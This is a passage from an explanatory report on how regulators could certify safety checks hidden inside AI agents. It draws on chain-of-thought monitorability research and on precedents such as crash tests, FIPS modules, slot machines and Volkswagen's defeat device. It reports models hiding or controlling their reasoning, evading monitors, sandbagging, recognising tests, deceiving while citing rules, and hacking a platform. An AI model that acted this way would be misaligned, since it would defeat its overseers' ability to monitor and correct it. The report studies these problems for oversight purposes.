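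The score is called g-mean². In its basic form, it is the share of real cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases it correctly clears. A monitor that catches 90% of real cases and clears 80% of innocent ones scores 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores zero because it clears no innocent cases.

Intervention tests need extra care, because a hint can appear to change an answer when the model has simply varied from one attempt to the next. OpenAI runs each problem 30 times with the hint and 30 times without. The estimated effect is the difference between the two rates:

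TE = p₁ − p₀

Here p₁ is how often the model gives the hinted answer with the hint, and p₀ is how often it gives that answer without the hint. OpenAI originally kept every problem with an estimated effect above zero. But if the hint does nothing, about half of the estimates will be above zero by chance, and the monitor then loses points for missing an influence that didn't exist.

The revised method uses 60% of the runs to decide whether a problem qualifies and the other 40% to calculate the score, so chance results in the first group can't inflate the score. To qualify, a problem must show an effect of more than 1.96 standard errors. If fewer than 10% of the problems show a real effect, OpenAI doesn't report a score.

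This correction changed OpenAI's finding that monitorability fell late in a model's training in a test of sandbagging (deliberately performing badly). With the new method, too few problems qualified from about training step 600 onwards to draw a conclusion. The hint had mostly stopped working, so the monitor had little to detect. A certifier using the original method would have recorded a decline that the data didn't support.

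A perfect monitorability score would mean that a reader can tell from the text whether the office agent will delete the records. It wouldn't prove that the agent's check works. The text could be informative because it drives the decision, or because the agent is reporting a decision it has already made.

### Why it helps if a model can't control its reasoning text

How much a reader can learn from the written reasoning depends partly on whether the model can control it. In March 2026 OpenAI published a study of chain-of-thought controllability, or how well a model follows instructions about the form or content of its reasoning. The researchers created more than 13,000 tasks by taking problems from established benchmarks and adding one instruction to each, such as to reason only in lowercase, avoid certain relevant words, or end every sentence with a given word. A model's score was the share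 of its chains of thought that followed the instruction.

All 13 reasoning models scored poorly, from 0.1% to 15.4%. Models often wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, then kept breaking it. Larger models had somewhat more control, but control fell with longer reasoning and with reinforcement learning. One small open model's score dropped more than tenfold during this training. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised scores only slightly.

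This weakness makes the text better evidence. Suppose agents that check for authorisation produce a clean-looking chain of thought 95% of the time. If agents that skip the check produce one only 10% of the time, a clean chain of thought raises the odds that the agent checked by a factor of 9.5. If they produce one 80% of the time, the odds rise by a factor of only about 1.2, and the inspector learns almost nothing. These numbers are invented, but the same logic applies whenever an inspector treats clean reasoning as a good sign.

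Writing in lowercase is very different from concealing an intention, and OpenAI presents these tasks as a practical stand-in. A model might be bad at unusual formatting but good at leaving out an awkward fact. According to *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026), it is still unclear whether models with more control are harder to monitor. The paper cites an experiment in which skill at starting sentences with a required phrase predicted whether models would obscure their reasoning after training on documents about monitoring, but skill at changing upper and lower case did not.

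### What changed with GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI called the March results reassuring but warned that they might not last. Six months later it released Astra, which had far more control over its reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI compared chains of thought of similar length (750 to 1,250 tokens) because longer ones are harder to control. UK AISI ran its own controllability test and checked which maths problems the models could solve without writing any reasoning.

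| Measurement | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning that followed the instruction, OpenAI | 1.7% | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Reasoning that followed the instruction, UK AISI | – | 48% | 93% |
| Maths time horizon without written reasoning, UK AISI | – | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

The time horizon is how long people take to solve competition problems that the model solves half of the time. It rose more than eightfold between two successive models. UK AISI cautions that the figure for Astra may be too high if its training data included some of the problems.

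Astra's reasoning was also less informative when nobody had asked it to hide anything. Averaged over OpenAI's tests, a monitor that read only the chain of thought did worse on Astra than on Sol at most lengths. The main reason was that Astra's chains of thought were shorter, more of them were empty or nearly so, and they often left out evidence the monitor needed. When OpenAI compared longer chains of thought of equal length, much of the gap closed.

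In tests of destructive actions, and in health questions involving a patient's opinion, Astra stayed harder to monitor even when it wrote at length. The researchers changed the task in a way that shifted Astra's answers, but its chain of thought gave reasons that looked unrelated to the change. An inspector of the office agent should worry about this more than about short reasoning, because a full and sensible chain of thought that omits the real influence can lead the inspector to stop looking, whereas an empty one shows that evidence is missing.

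Some of the apparent failures came from the tests. In one test about asking users for confirmation, the monitor and the grader sometimes disagreed about which file operations needed confirmation. In other cases, the user had given approval in a later message that the monitor couldn't see. The office agent's certifier would have the same problem unless it first defined exactly what counts as an approved deletion.

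Monitors that saw only Astra's actions and answers did better than with Sol. In two of the tests the improvement was real, because Astra's final answers more often acknowledged what had influenced them. But a monitor that saw everything, the kind OpenAI uses in practice, generally did worse.

UK AISI found Astra's reasoning mostly understandable, though compressed and with more unclear phrases. It also found that the reasoning summaries customers can request were often missing. In long simulated hacking tasks, up to 80% were absent, which would have left an outside inspector who relied on them with very little to read.

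OpenAI doesn't fully know why Astra's control increased. It is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the chain of thought, and quite confident that architectural changes didn't cause the rise. Astra's control grew during reinforcement learning, the opposite of what the March study found in a small open model. The rise also coincided with Astra's greater ability to work without written reasoning.

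OpenAI released Astra anyway because it judged the model better behaved. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as for Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. The system card lists 34 flags for Astra and 73 for Sol. That is encouraging, but a monitor produced the flags, and monitoring had become less reliable, so some of the drop may be misbehaviour that the monitor missed. A certifier who accepted fewer flags as proof of safety would be relying on a monitor whose accuracy is in doubt.

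### Why better models may need less text

Later research suggests that what happened with Astra has a more general cause. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined how different stages of development affect two warning signs: what a model can do without a chain of thought, and how well it can control one. In pretraining, the first stage, a model learns to predict large amounts of text. The study found that models with lower perplexity after this stage, meaning they predicted text better, could do more without written reasoning. Some changes in architecture had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase a model's control over its chain of thought.

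Developers aim for lower perplexity in pretraining. If lower perplexity also lets a model do without written reasoning, monitorability declines as a side effect of ordinary progress. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, draganover (2026) collects further evidence for the link and calls on all leading developers to publish their own figures. OpenAI acknowledges that both of its warning signs are imperfect. A model that can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning may still write it out, but the inspector can no longer assume that it had to.

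UK AISI also reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening in the models it tests before release (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) adds that some have weakened faster than the institute expected when it first warned of the problem in May 2026.

The speed of this change matters as much for certification as its direction. If a certifier had approved an OpenAI model in March 2026 partly because models could barely control their reasoning, they could not have used that reason to approve the model released in September.

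### Recurrent depth and the dispute over Astra

An ordinary model sends each token through its layers once, so the number of layers limits how many consecutive steps it can take before it has to write something down. Researchers call this limit the model's depth.

Recurrent depth raises the limit by sending the hidden state through some layers again before the model produces the next token. A model with 40 layers that ran all of them twice would have the depth of an 80-layer model without the extra weights. The additional steps produce no text. The model still writes tokens, so this is a milder change than ALCA's latent reasoning, which skips them. Researchers call model reasoning in a form people can't read "neuralese".

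The dispute began when The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported, shortly before Astra's release, that a new technique made the model reveal less of its thinking. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, identifies the technique as recurrent depth and quotes the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt as saying that, if the report was true, it "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Marcus (2026), in *Red Alert*, notes that OpenAI itself said better monitoring might have prevented an earlier incident in which its models hacked the AI platform Hugging Face.

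Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that Astra's depth "is within a factor of two of GPT-4", a 2023 model that could do little without writing things down. He did not deny that Astra uses recurrence. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (Kahn, 2026) reports his assurance that OpenAI is committed to keeping its models' chains of thought interpretable. He has also warned against a race toward models that cannot be monitored, according to *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026). In 2025 he co-wrote a paper asking developers to measure and report how monitorable their models are.

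Pachocki's figure counts against the most alarming interpretation, because a model with at most twice GPT-4's depth can't carry out an indefinitely long plan between one token and the next. But depth limits only the number of consecutive steps, and a better-trained model may achieve much more in each step. UK AISI's time horizon, which rose steeply, is closer to what a certifier wants to know. Critics also object on principle. Hashim reports that some think no company should give up any monitorability for performance, because competitors will then find it easier to do the same.

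The dispute changes little for the office agent, whose check is probably simple enough to do without text. Recurrent depth matters more for mechanisms that have to weigh a long policy against a complicated situation, because a certifier could once have argued that the model must write down its reasoning to do that.

### Looking inside when there is no text

If the text disappears, an inspector can still examine the model's internal numbers. The simplest tool is a probe like the one in ALCA. To build one for the office agent, researchers would collect cases with and without a manager's approval and train the probe to distinguish the agent's internal states in the two groups. If the probe works on new cases, the agent's internal state contains information about approval.

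A probe detects only what it was trained to detect. It could show that the agent registered the missing approval, but not that the agent relied on a cancelled backup, unless a researcher had thought to look for backups too. It also can't show that the agent used the information. To test that, an inspector has to intervene, for example by patching the hidden states from an approved request into an unapproved one and checking whether the agent now goes ahead with the deletion. Patching can show that a state matters, but it doesn't explain what the state means. No current tool can turn a model's hidden computation into a complete account that an inspector could check line by line.

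Some developers have begun to use simple probes in products. More ambitious methods, which try to trace how a model reaches a decision, help researchers in experimental audits but aren't mature enough for wide use where safety depends on them. OpenAI is investigating probes and similar monitors, and ways to train models to confess to misbehaviour. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a critical commentary on the system card, says this work offers no promising backup plan yet and that the investment is unlikely to produce results in time.

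For *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts from AI developers, government, non-profits and universities. They concluded that the foundations of current oversight are likely to erode without effective intervention, and recommended investing in newer methods as fallbacks. The experts disagreed about how urgent the problem of missing text is. According to *Loss of oversight*, a post about the report, they also disagreed about whether architectures with latent reasoning will take over at all.

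Training might also make the written reasoning informative again. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a method that encourages a model to keep as much information as possible about its output in its chain of thought. The method substantially restored monitorability in models that researchers had deliberately made harder to monitor, for instance by compressing their reasoning. In ordinary models, it also helped both text monitors and probes predict safety-related behaviour on three benchmarks.

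This is promising for monitoring, but a certifier should be careful with it because the training rewards text that predicts the output. Text that accurately states a decision predicts the output just as well as the reasoning that led to it. An inspector would therefore have even more reason to run the editing and patching tests after such training.

### Evidence or explanation?

Researchers disagree about how useful the written reasoning is as evidence. In a 2025 position paper, Korbak, Pachocki and colleagues argue that monitoring chains of thought will miss some misbehaviour, as every other known method does, but works well enough to use alongside those methods.

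The opposing view is that these texts are not explanations. A model produces them because they tend to lead to good answers or because they resemble the reasoning in its training data, and they can do either without describing how it reached the answer. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues lean toward this view, suggesting that visible reasoning may sometimes be a justification after the fact or a matter of style. The text can also be unrelated to the answer. In one of OpenAI's examples, Astra was asked a trivia question and told to think about anything else. It wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, and still answered correctly.

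That question needed only memory, however. There is better evidence that models rely partly on their written reasoning to solve harder problems. Astra sometimes succeeded when OpenAI instructed it to evade its monitors, but OpenAI found no sign that it could hide the reasoning needed for a difficult task inside unrelated text. In the patching experiments, too, answers to maths problems tended to depend more on the written steps when the problems required more intermediate calculation.

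The two camps are also partly answering different questions. A monitor needs text that predicts behaviour, as Guan and colleagues point out, and text can do that without explaining the behaviour. A certificate for the mechanism needs more, because it would state that the check decides what the agent does. The sceptics' objection therefore applies to the certificate even if Korbak and colleagues are right about monitoring.

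Written reasoning is better evidence that a safety mechanism failed than that it worked. If the office agent writes that nobody has approved the deletion and then deletes the records, the inspector has found a failure and can refuse the certificate, whatever the hidden computation looked like. If the agent writes a careful check and then asks permission, the inspector knows that it behaved well this time, but not whether it asked because of the check. To find that out, someone has to change the check and run the agent again.

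## Has the law required unseen safety features before?

Lawmakers have required features that users can't see, such as the airbag inside a steering wheel and the program that decides whether a slot machine pays. Regulators have found ways to certify many of them. How much of the inside the certifier sees varies from almost nothing in car crash tests to the source code in gambling.

### Crash tests and the dummy's neck

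The US National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 requires federal car safety standards to be practicable, to meet the need for safety and to be "stated in objective terms". The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes the standards, and manufacturers certify that their own cars meet them. No official approves a car before it goes on sale, but NHTSA can test it afterwards and penalise the manufacturer if the car fails.

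In 1971 NHTSA issued a standard for passive restraints, which protect people in a crash without their having to do anything. At the time, only 20% to 30% of people used a lap belt, and 1% to 5% used a lap and shoulder belt. The standard limited the forces that instruments in a test dummy could record when the car hit a fixed barrier at 30 miles per hour, and added angled, side and rollover tests. All new cars had to pass by August 1975. The standard didn't name airbags, but the manufacturers said that only an airbag could meet it.

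In *Chrysler Corporation v. Department of Transportation* (1972), the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit rejected the argument by Chrysler, Ford and others that NHTSA could require only technology that already existed. But it agreed with them that the crash-test dummy was too loosely specified. NHTSA had adopted a specification from the Society of Automotive Engineers that allowed the dummy's neck to be anywhere from very stiff to very flexible, which changed the forces on its head. The rules for the chest and head were loose too, so two dummies could both meet the specification and give different readings in the same crash. The society's own subcommittee had said that the document described a research tool and could serve only as a guide.

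The court held that an objective test must give identical results under identical conditions, settle compliance by a rational procedure, and rely on instruments instead of people's opinions. NHTSA had promised to disregard a failed test if it concluded that differences between dummies had caused the failure. The judges called this promise "illusory" because it replaced a measurement with the agency's judgement. They accepted that the government could require manufacturers to invent a safety device, but not that it could make them invent the test as well. They told NHTSA to specify a proper dummy and to delay the passive-restraint requirement until a reasonable time after that.

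Judge Miller, who dissented in part, thought "objective" should simply mean "measurable". Miller argued that the act separates a safety standard from the method of checking it, and feared that the ruling would indefinitely postpone a device that could save many lives. Passive restraints were still only one of three options open to manufacturers when the Department of Transportation (1976) announced a hearing on the future of the standard. Congress specifically required airbags in 1991, and they became compulsory in new cars later that decade. The dummy was only one cause of this long delay, since the industry and successive governments also fought over the rule itself.

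The manufacturers had also complained that the dummy poorly predicted injuries to people, but the court didn't rule on this. A better specification would make the dummy's readings consistent, but they could still predict injury poorly. Tests of AI models can also give consistent results that poorly predict behaviour in real use, especially if the models can detect that they are being tested.

NHTSA can apply such a standard without understanding how an airbag works. Instruments in the crash-test dummy record the forces on it, and the manufacturer can meet the limits however it likes.

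### A mandate that came before its test

In November 2021 Congress ordered a hidden safety feature before anyone had a workable test for it. The Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act gave the government three years to require that new passenger cars detect impaired drivers and prevent or limit their driving. A car could do this by monitoring how the person drives, by measuring blood alcohol, or both. The system had to work passively, which NHTSA takes to mean without any direct action by the people in the car, such as blowing into a tube.

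The deadline passed in November 2024 without a rule. NHTSA had published only an advance notice, in January 2024, which asked for information and drew more than 3,000 comments. The act allows an extension of up to three years, but NHTSA's February 2026 report to Congress, *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology*, gives no date for a rule. By late October 2026 NHTSA had still not formally proposed one, according to *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* (Fix, 2026), a column critical of the mandate.

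NHTSA reports that no car in production can passively measure whether a driver is over the legal alcohol limit. It also warns that even a system with 99.9% accuracy could produce millions to tens of millions of mistakes a year. The total could be higher still. Americans make about 227 billion driving trips a year, so if every car had the system, a 0.1% error rate would produce about 227 million mistakes.

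Most of those mistakes would affect sober people, because drunk driving makes up a small share of all driving. NHTSA cites an estimate of 127 million episodes of alcohol-impaired driving in 2020. A system that was right 99.9% of the time about both drunk and sober drivers would stop nearly all of those trips, plus about 227 million sober ones, so nearly two-thirds of the drivers it stopped would be sober. The office agent's check has the same problem if almost all the deletions employees request are legitimate. A certifier can learn little from an accuracy figure without an estimate of how often the dangerous case occurs.

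NHTSA also needs a test that lets manufacturers know for certain, when they certify a car, whether it would pass. The agency has built a prototype device that simulates a drunk person's breath, and it is exploring an equivalent for touch sensors. Like crash dummies, these devices provide the same input every time. Cameras that infer impairment from a driver's gaze or steering will need different tools. Someone will have to define what a drunk driver's gaze looks like before anyone can build a device to imitate it.

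Even if detection were perfect, it would still be unclear what the car should do next. Refusing to start is probably effective if the driver hasn't set off, but stopping in a traffic lane could cause a crash. The decision is easier for the office agent, which can usually stop and ask without causing much disruption.

Congress also remains divided over the mandate. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 268 to 164 against cutting off its funds, as CBT News' *House rejects GOP bid to block anti-drunken driving technology in new vehicles* reports. In June the House Appropriations Committee voted 34 to 27 to approve a spending bill that would block funds for developing the rule, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill Blocking Drunk Driving ‘Kill Switch’* (2026). In 1974 Congress barred NHTSA from requiring a similar feature, an interlock that kept a car from starting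 until people fastened their seat belts.

The missing test only partly explains the delay. The Congressional Research Service's *NHTSA's Authorities and Rulemaking Process* reports that Congress ordered 22 rules from NHTSA between 2012 and 2015, and that the agency had issued six by 2022, all late. Rules with a clear test can also be delayed. NHTSA issued a final rule on automatic emergency braking in 2024, with defined test speeds such as up to 45 miles per hour for a possible collision with a pedestrian. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) reports that the agency now proposes to move the deadline from 2029 to 2031. The manufacturers and the regulator know what a braking system must do to pass and are arguing about the deadline, whereas NHTSA hasn't yet decided how accurate a system for detecting impaired driving must be.

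### Known answers for encryption

Encryption is much easier to test, because a correct calculation has exactly one result. US federal agencies that use encryption to protect sensitive information must use government-validated cryptographic modules, which are the hardware or software that encrypts data and protects the keys. The current standard for these modules is Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 140-3.

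An accredited independent laboratory tests the module, and a government programme then reviews the laboratory's report and validates the module, according to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Each requirement comes with a list of the evidence the vendor must supply and the checks the tester must make. The laboratory sees the module's internals, including design documents and source code, but buyers see only the certificate.

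The module also has to test itself after it leaves the laboratory. At start-up it checks that nobody has altered its software. It also has to test each cryptographic method before first using it, and many modules do this at start-up too. They usually use a known-answer test, in which the module performs a calculation whose correct result its makers stored in advance. For example, the hash function SHA-256, which turns any text into a fixed-length string, always turns "abc" into a string that begins with ba7816bf. If the module gets anything else, it has to stop and report an error.

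One short calculation is good evidence here because the module follows the same instructions for every input, so a fault in them will usually make the result for "abc" wrong too. The test doesn't show whether the module leaks its keys or chooses predictable ones, so the laboratory has to check for such weaknesses separately.

A validation covers a particular version of a module, and NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Management Manual* (2025) sets out when a changed module must be revalidated. Changes that don't affect security need less testing. When a vendor fixes a security flaw, customers may have to choose between the certified version and the repaired one. The scheme itself also needs upkeep, and NIST's *FIPS 140-3 IG and RFG Announcements* (2026) includes an update to the guidance on self-tests from 20 November 2026.

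### Slot machines and their signatures

Gambling regulators inspect the inner workings of a product most closely. Nevada's Gaming Control Board has its own laboratory, and many other regulators rely on private ones such as Gaming Laboratories International. The law typically requires a machine to choose outcomes at random and pay back a minimum share of bets over the long run. The manufacturer gives the laboratory the machine's source code, the instructions as its programmers wrote them. Examiners read the parts that determine outcomes, calculate the expected payout, and confirm that this code produces the program in the machine.

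They also test the output statistically, since a single spin can't show whether the odds are correct. If a symbol is meant to come up once in 20 spins, it should come up about 50,000 times in a million simulated spins. Chance alone would move that count by a few hundred, so a count of 52,000 would mean something was wrong.

A machine on the casino floor could be running a different program from the one approved in the laboratory, so regulators record a signature of the approved version. The signature is a short string calculated from the whole program, and changing a single character of the program changes the string. An inspector can recalculate the signature from a machine in use and compare it with the recorded one.

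The method depends on the people and equipment that do the checking. In the 1990s a programmer at Nevada's gaming board used his inside access to rig slot machines. Letting a certifier see everything therefore creates a risk that insiders could misuse that access, in addition to AI developers' worries about commercial secrets.

### Driverless cars and the safety case

New United Nations rules on automated driving rely mostly on the manufacturer's evidence and working practices. They cover cars that do all of the driving under defined conditions, including those that may ask a person to take over. The rules take this approach because nobody can list the right response to everything a driverless car might meet on the road, and because much of the car's software is learned from data, so an examiner couldn't work out how it will drive by reading the code.

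In March 2026, a co-chair of the drafting group told a UN meeting that the rules depend less on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria than on a safety management system, a safety case, and monitoring and reporting once the cars are on the road, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). A safety management system is the company's procedures for finding hazards, testing changes and dealing with problems. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the car is safe enough for a stated use.

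Manufacturers will still have to test the car in simulation, on test tracks and on public roads, as GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes, and show that their simulations are credible. Auditors will examine the safety management system. The manufacturer must also provide evidence that the car poses "no unreasonable risk", and the car must record safety data. The certifier sees much of the company's reasoning about the car, but doesn't have to trace how the software produced a particular turn of the wheel.

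The rules were not yet in force at the start of December 2026. Countries voted for them in June, and a notice from the United Nations (2026) on 30 July started a six-month period for objections. The rules will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than one-fifth of the parties to the 1958 agreement object. A car approved in one of those countries can then go on sale in the others without further checks. The United States, China and Canada backed the same rules under a separate 1998 agreement, which doesn't require countries to accept each other's approvals, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. Each still has to put the rules into domestic law.

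The UN rules may be difficult to adopt in the United States because they rely on auditors' judgment. Two competent auditors could read the same safety case and disagree about whether a risk is unreasonable, and the Sixth Circuit ruled that such opinions cannot decide whether a car complies. To turn the UN rules into a federal safety standard, NHTSA would have to find measurable substitutes for much of what the auditors judge.

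Important details were still undecided in 2026. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that a February workshop on the accompanying guidance covered audit procedures and the scope of the safety case, among other topics. In May, experts discussed whether "other road users" should include animals, and some asked whether a car would then have to respond to insects. The office agent's certifier would have to settle equally awkward questions about what counts as a backup and who counts as having authority.

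### What made certification possible

Four features helped certifiers in these cases: an output they could measure, a known right answer, a program they could read, and a version that stayed the same. Few of the products had all four.

| Product | Measurable output | Known right answer | Readable program | Stable version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive restraint | Forces on the dummy | Limits on those forces | Not needed | Yes, for each car model |
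| Impaired-driving detection | Whether the car stops the driver | Clear for blood alcohol, unclear for behaviour | Not needed | No product in production yet |
| Cryptographic module | The result of a calculation | Yes, exactly | Yes | Yes, with revalidation after changes |
| Slot machine | Outcomes over many spins | Only for the overall pattern | Yes | Yes, with a signature to prove it |
| Driverless car | Behaviour in tests and on the road | Only in some situations | Only in part | No, but the maker has to manage changes |
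| Office agent's safety check | Whether it deletes or asks | Only in clear cases | No | Only until the model or settings change |

The office agent's behaviour is as measurable as a crash, because a tester can check whether the records were deleted. But language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same request can lead the agent to delete records in one run and ask a question in the next. The Sixth Circuit's definition requires identical results, so a strict reading would rule out any test of such a model. Gambling laboratories handle randomness by testing many outcomes, and a certifier could do the same here.

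Suppose the limit is a 1% rate of wrongful deletions, and an agent passes if it makes no more than 10 wrongful deletions in 1,000 independent test requests. An agent with a true rate of 0.5% would pass about 99% of the time, and one with a true rate of 2% would pass about 1% of the time. An agent exactly at the limit would pass about 58% of the time, so its developer couldn't predict the result, just as carmakers couldn't predict what NHTSA's dummy would record. A developer could avoid this problem by keeping the agent's true rate well below 1%. A court might accept such a test as objective, but NHTSA's insistence on certainty suggests that the test would fit poorly with US car law, at least.

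It is harder to measure whether the check causes the behaviour. The available methods, such as editing the agent's reasoning or patching its internal states, are roughly as standardised as the crash dummy was in 1971. Researchers use them productively, but two laboratories could choose different edits, layers or control tokens and get different results from the same model. Counts that depend on people reading chains of thought, as in the anti-scheming study, are even further from meeting the court's definition.

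NHTSA pointed out in the Chrysler dispute that it could specify every detail of the crash-test dummy's design, since the dummy was only a measuring instrument. AI regulators could similarly specify the test requests, the edits and the model that grades the results. That would make the results comparable, but developers could train their models on a published test, so some requests would have to stay secret.

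The simplest cases have known answers. For example, the agent should ask before making a permanent deletion that nobody has approved. A company could borrow the start-up test from cryptography and give the agent a few such requests on dummy files each morning, before it gets access to real ones. This would be an easy way to notice that someone had turned off the agent's reasoning or installed a different model. Passing would prove much less than it does for a cryptographic module, because an agent that handles one wording correctly can fail on another. An agent, unlike a cryptographic algorithm such as SHA-256, might also recognise the test.

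An AI model's weights are a fixed file, so an inspector with access could calculate a signature from them, as inspectors do for slot machines, and confirm that they are the weights the certifier tested. But a slot machine examiner has also read the program and knows how it picks a winner, whereas nobody can read the office agent's check out of its weights in that way.

A certificate can name a specific model version and its settings, as a FIPS validation names a module. But models are replaced so quickly that if validation took a year, the scheme would mostly certify models that customers had stopped using. The UN approach handles new versions better because auditors assess how the company manages them, though this gives less assurance about any one version.

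Driverless cars are probably the closest of the five precedents. Like AI models, they run learned software, face an open-ended set of situations and get frequent updates. They are also the least tested precedent, since the UN regulation hasn't yet taken effect and nobody knows how well its audits will work.

### Requiring a result or requiring a design

A performance standard sets a result and lets the manufacturer choose how to achieve it, while a design standard specifies the feature itself. A performance standard for the office agent might limit how often it deletes irreplaceable records without approval. A design standard might require it to consider authorisation in its reasoning before every deletion.

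In the Chrysler case, the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, argued that striking down the rule because of its test dummy would let a minor part decide the fate of the whole. The judges answered that the injury limits and test procedures were the main part of the rule, and the hardware was secondary. Without an adequate test, they wrote, the rule would in effect order manufacturers to install airbags while giving nobody a way to tell whether the airbags worked. A law today that required a safety mechanism inside a model's hidden reasoning would be open to the same criticism.

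Design standards can also allow a product to comply without being safe. In *Contini by Contini v. Hyundai Motor Co* (1995), in a federal court in New York, Hyundai argued that a federal seat-belt rule was a design standard, so how the belt performed in the accident was irrelevant to compliance. An AI developer could make the same argument about a model that writes the required paragraph on authorisation and then deletes the records anyway. Some models in the anti-scheming study behaved similarly, citing their rules correctly and still deceiving.

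Performance standards have a different weakness in that they cover only the conditions tested. Manufacturers can design a product to do well in the test and worse elsewhere, as Volkswagen did with its diesel engines. Even an honest developer can't test every situation, which remains the best argument for also requiring a particular mechanism.

FIPS 140-3 shows that a design requirement can work when a laboratory can test the feature directly. The standard requires self-tests, and a laboratory can deliberately make one fail to see whether the module stops encrypting. An equivalent test for the office agent would change its conclusion about authorisation and check whether it stops deleting. Until laboratories can do that reliably, a regulator has a stronger case for limiting wrongful deletions than for prescribing how the agent should think about them.

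The 2021 impaired-driving mandate shows that requiring a result isn't enough if the law doesn't define it clearly. Congress required cars to detect impairment "accurately" and left NHTSA to work out what that meant. A law requiring AI agents to check authorisation "reliably" would leave its regulator in the same position. Lawmakers could instead follow the Sixth Circuit's order and start the deadline only when a workable test exists. That would carry the danger Judge Miller saw, because developers who don't want the rule would have little reason to help finish the test.

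## How have certified but hidden mechanisms failed?

Volkswagen's cheating diesels had valid US emissions certificates. The Boeing 737 MAX was certified when two of the planes crashed. Security products were also certified even though an outsider may have been able to predict their supposedly random numbers. In each case, users couldn't see the faulty part, and the certifier had seen at most some of it.

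### Volkswagen's test mode

Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides (NOx), which harm the lungs. Volkswagen admitted in its 2017 plea agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice that supervisors realised in about 2006 that they couldn't design a diesel that met strict new US NOx limits and still attracted enough buyers. Engineers working under them wrote software that could distinguish a laboratory test from ordinary driving.

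The official test was easy for the software to recognise because regulators ran each car on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stays still, and followed a published schedule of speeds. When the software recognised the schedule, it ran the car in a mode that met the limits. On the road, it used another mode in which the emission controls were much less effective, and NOx sometimes reached 35 times the limit. In cars with the larger engine, the software also reduced the use of the urea solution that removes NOx, which allowed a smaller tank, a bigger boot and fewer services.

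Some Volkswagen engineers objected to the cheating in 2006. A supervisor told them to continue and, in effect, not to get caught. In 2012 parts began to fail in customers' cars, and engineers suspected that the cars were staying in test mode on the road, which strained the exhaust system. They changed the software so that cars started in road mode and switched to test mode only when they detected a test, partly from the angle of the steering wheel, since drivers don't steer during a dynamometer test. Volkswagen installed the new software in existing cars during maintenance and told regulators and customers that the update was an improvement.

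### The measurements on the road

The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, paid West Virginia University to test three diesel cars on Californian roads with portable equipment. Thiruvengadam (2019), one of the researchers, identifies the cars and puts the award at about $69,000. Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, reported these NOx results:

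| Car | On five road routes | In the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | 15 to 35 times the limit | About half the limit |
| Volkswagen Passat | 5 to 20 times the limit | Just over a third of the limit |
| BMW X5 | At or below the limit, except about 10 times the limit on a hilly route | Not tested |

The researchers had checked the cars for fault codes and measured emissions with warm engines, which normally emit less than cold ones, so neither a known fault nor a cold start could explain the gap. They did not accuse anyone, and said their conclusions covered only these three cars.

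In WVU Today's *WVU emissions researchers help address automotive industry and regulatory challenges* (2017), Carder says that trip averages three to four times higher on the road than in the laboratory would not have been surprising. The BMW was therefore a valuable comparison, because it showed that a diesel could meet the limit on most of the same routes. It did badly in the hills, however, so one bad figure should not be given too much weight. Testing only in easy conditions would also have misled the researchers, because the Passat met the limit on flat stretches of motorway at a steady 120 kilometres per hour.

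California's regulator and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) spent more than a year asking Volkswagen increasingly specific questions and running further tests. Volkswagen supervisors decided to conceal the software while appearing to cooperate, and the company offered a series of explanations and fixes. The EPA formally accused Volkswagen on 18 September 2015. The EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* reports emissions of up to 40 times the standard.

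### Why the duty to disclose failed

US law already required manufacturers to disclose this kind of software. An auxiliary emission control device is any part of a car's design that senses a condition, such as speed or temperature, to change how the emission controls work. Some are legitimate, such as those that protect the engine from damage. A manufacturer applying for a certificate had to describe each device in detail and justify it. If a device weakened the controls in normal driving and no exception applied, the EPA treated it as a "defeat device" and refused the certificate.

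Volkswagen's employees described their emission controls to regulators in detail but left out the defeat device. The EPA could judge only the devices they disclosed, and the standard test couldn't reveal the omission because the engineers had designed the software to pass it. The agency knew that manufacturers might cheat, because it had accused Volkswagen in 1973, and several makers of truck engines in 1998, of installing defeat devices. But it had no routine road test for cars that could have checked the company's description against how the cars ran.

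Within days of accusing Volkswagen, the EPA told manufacturers it would add tests for defeat devices, as Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen* reports.

### Europe's repairs

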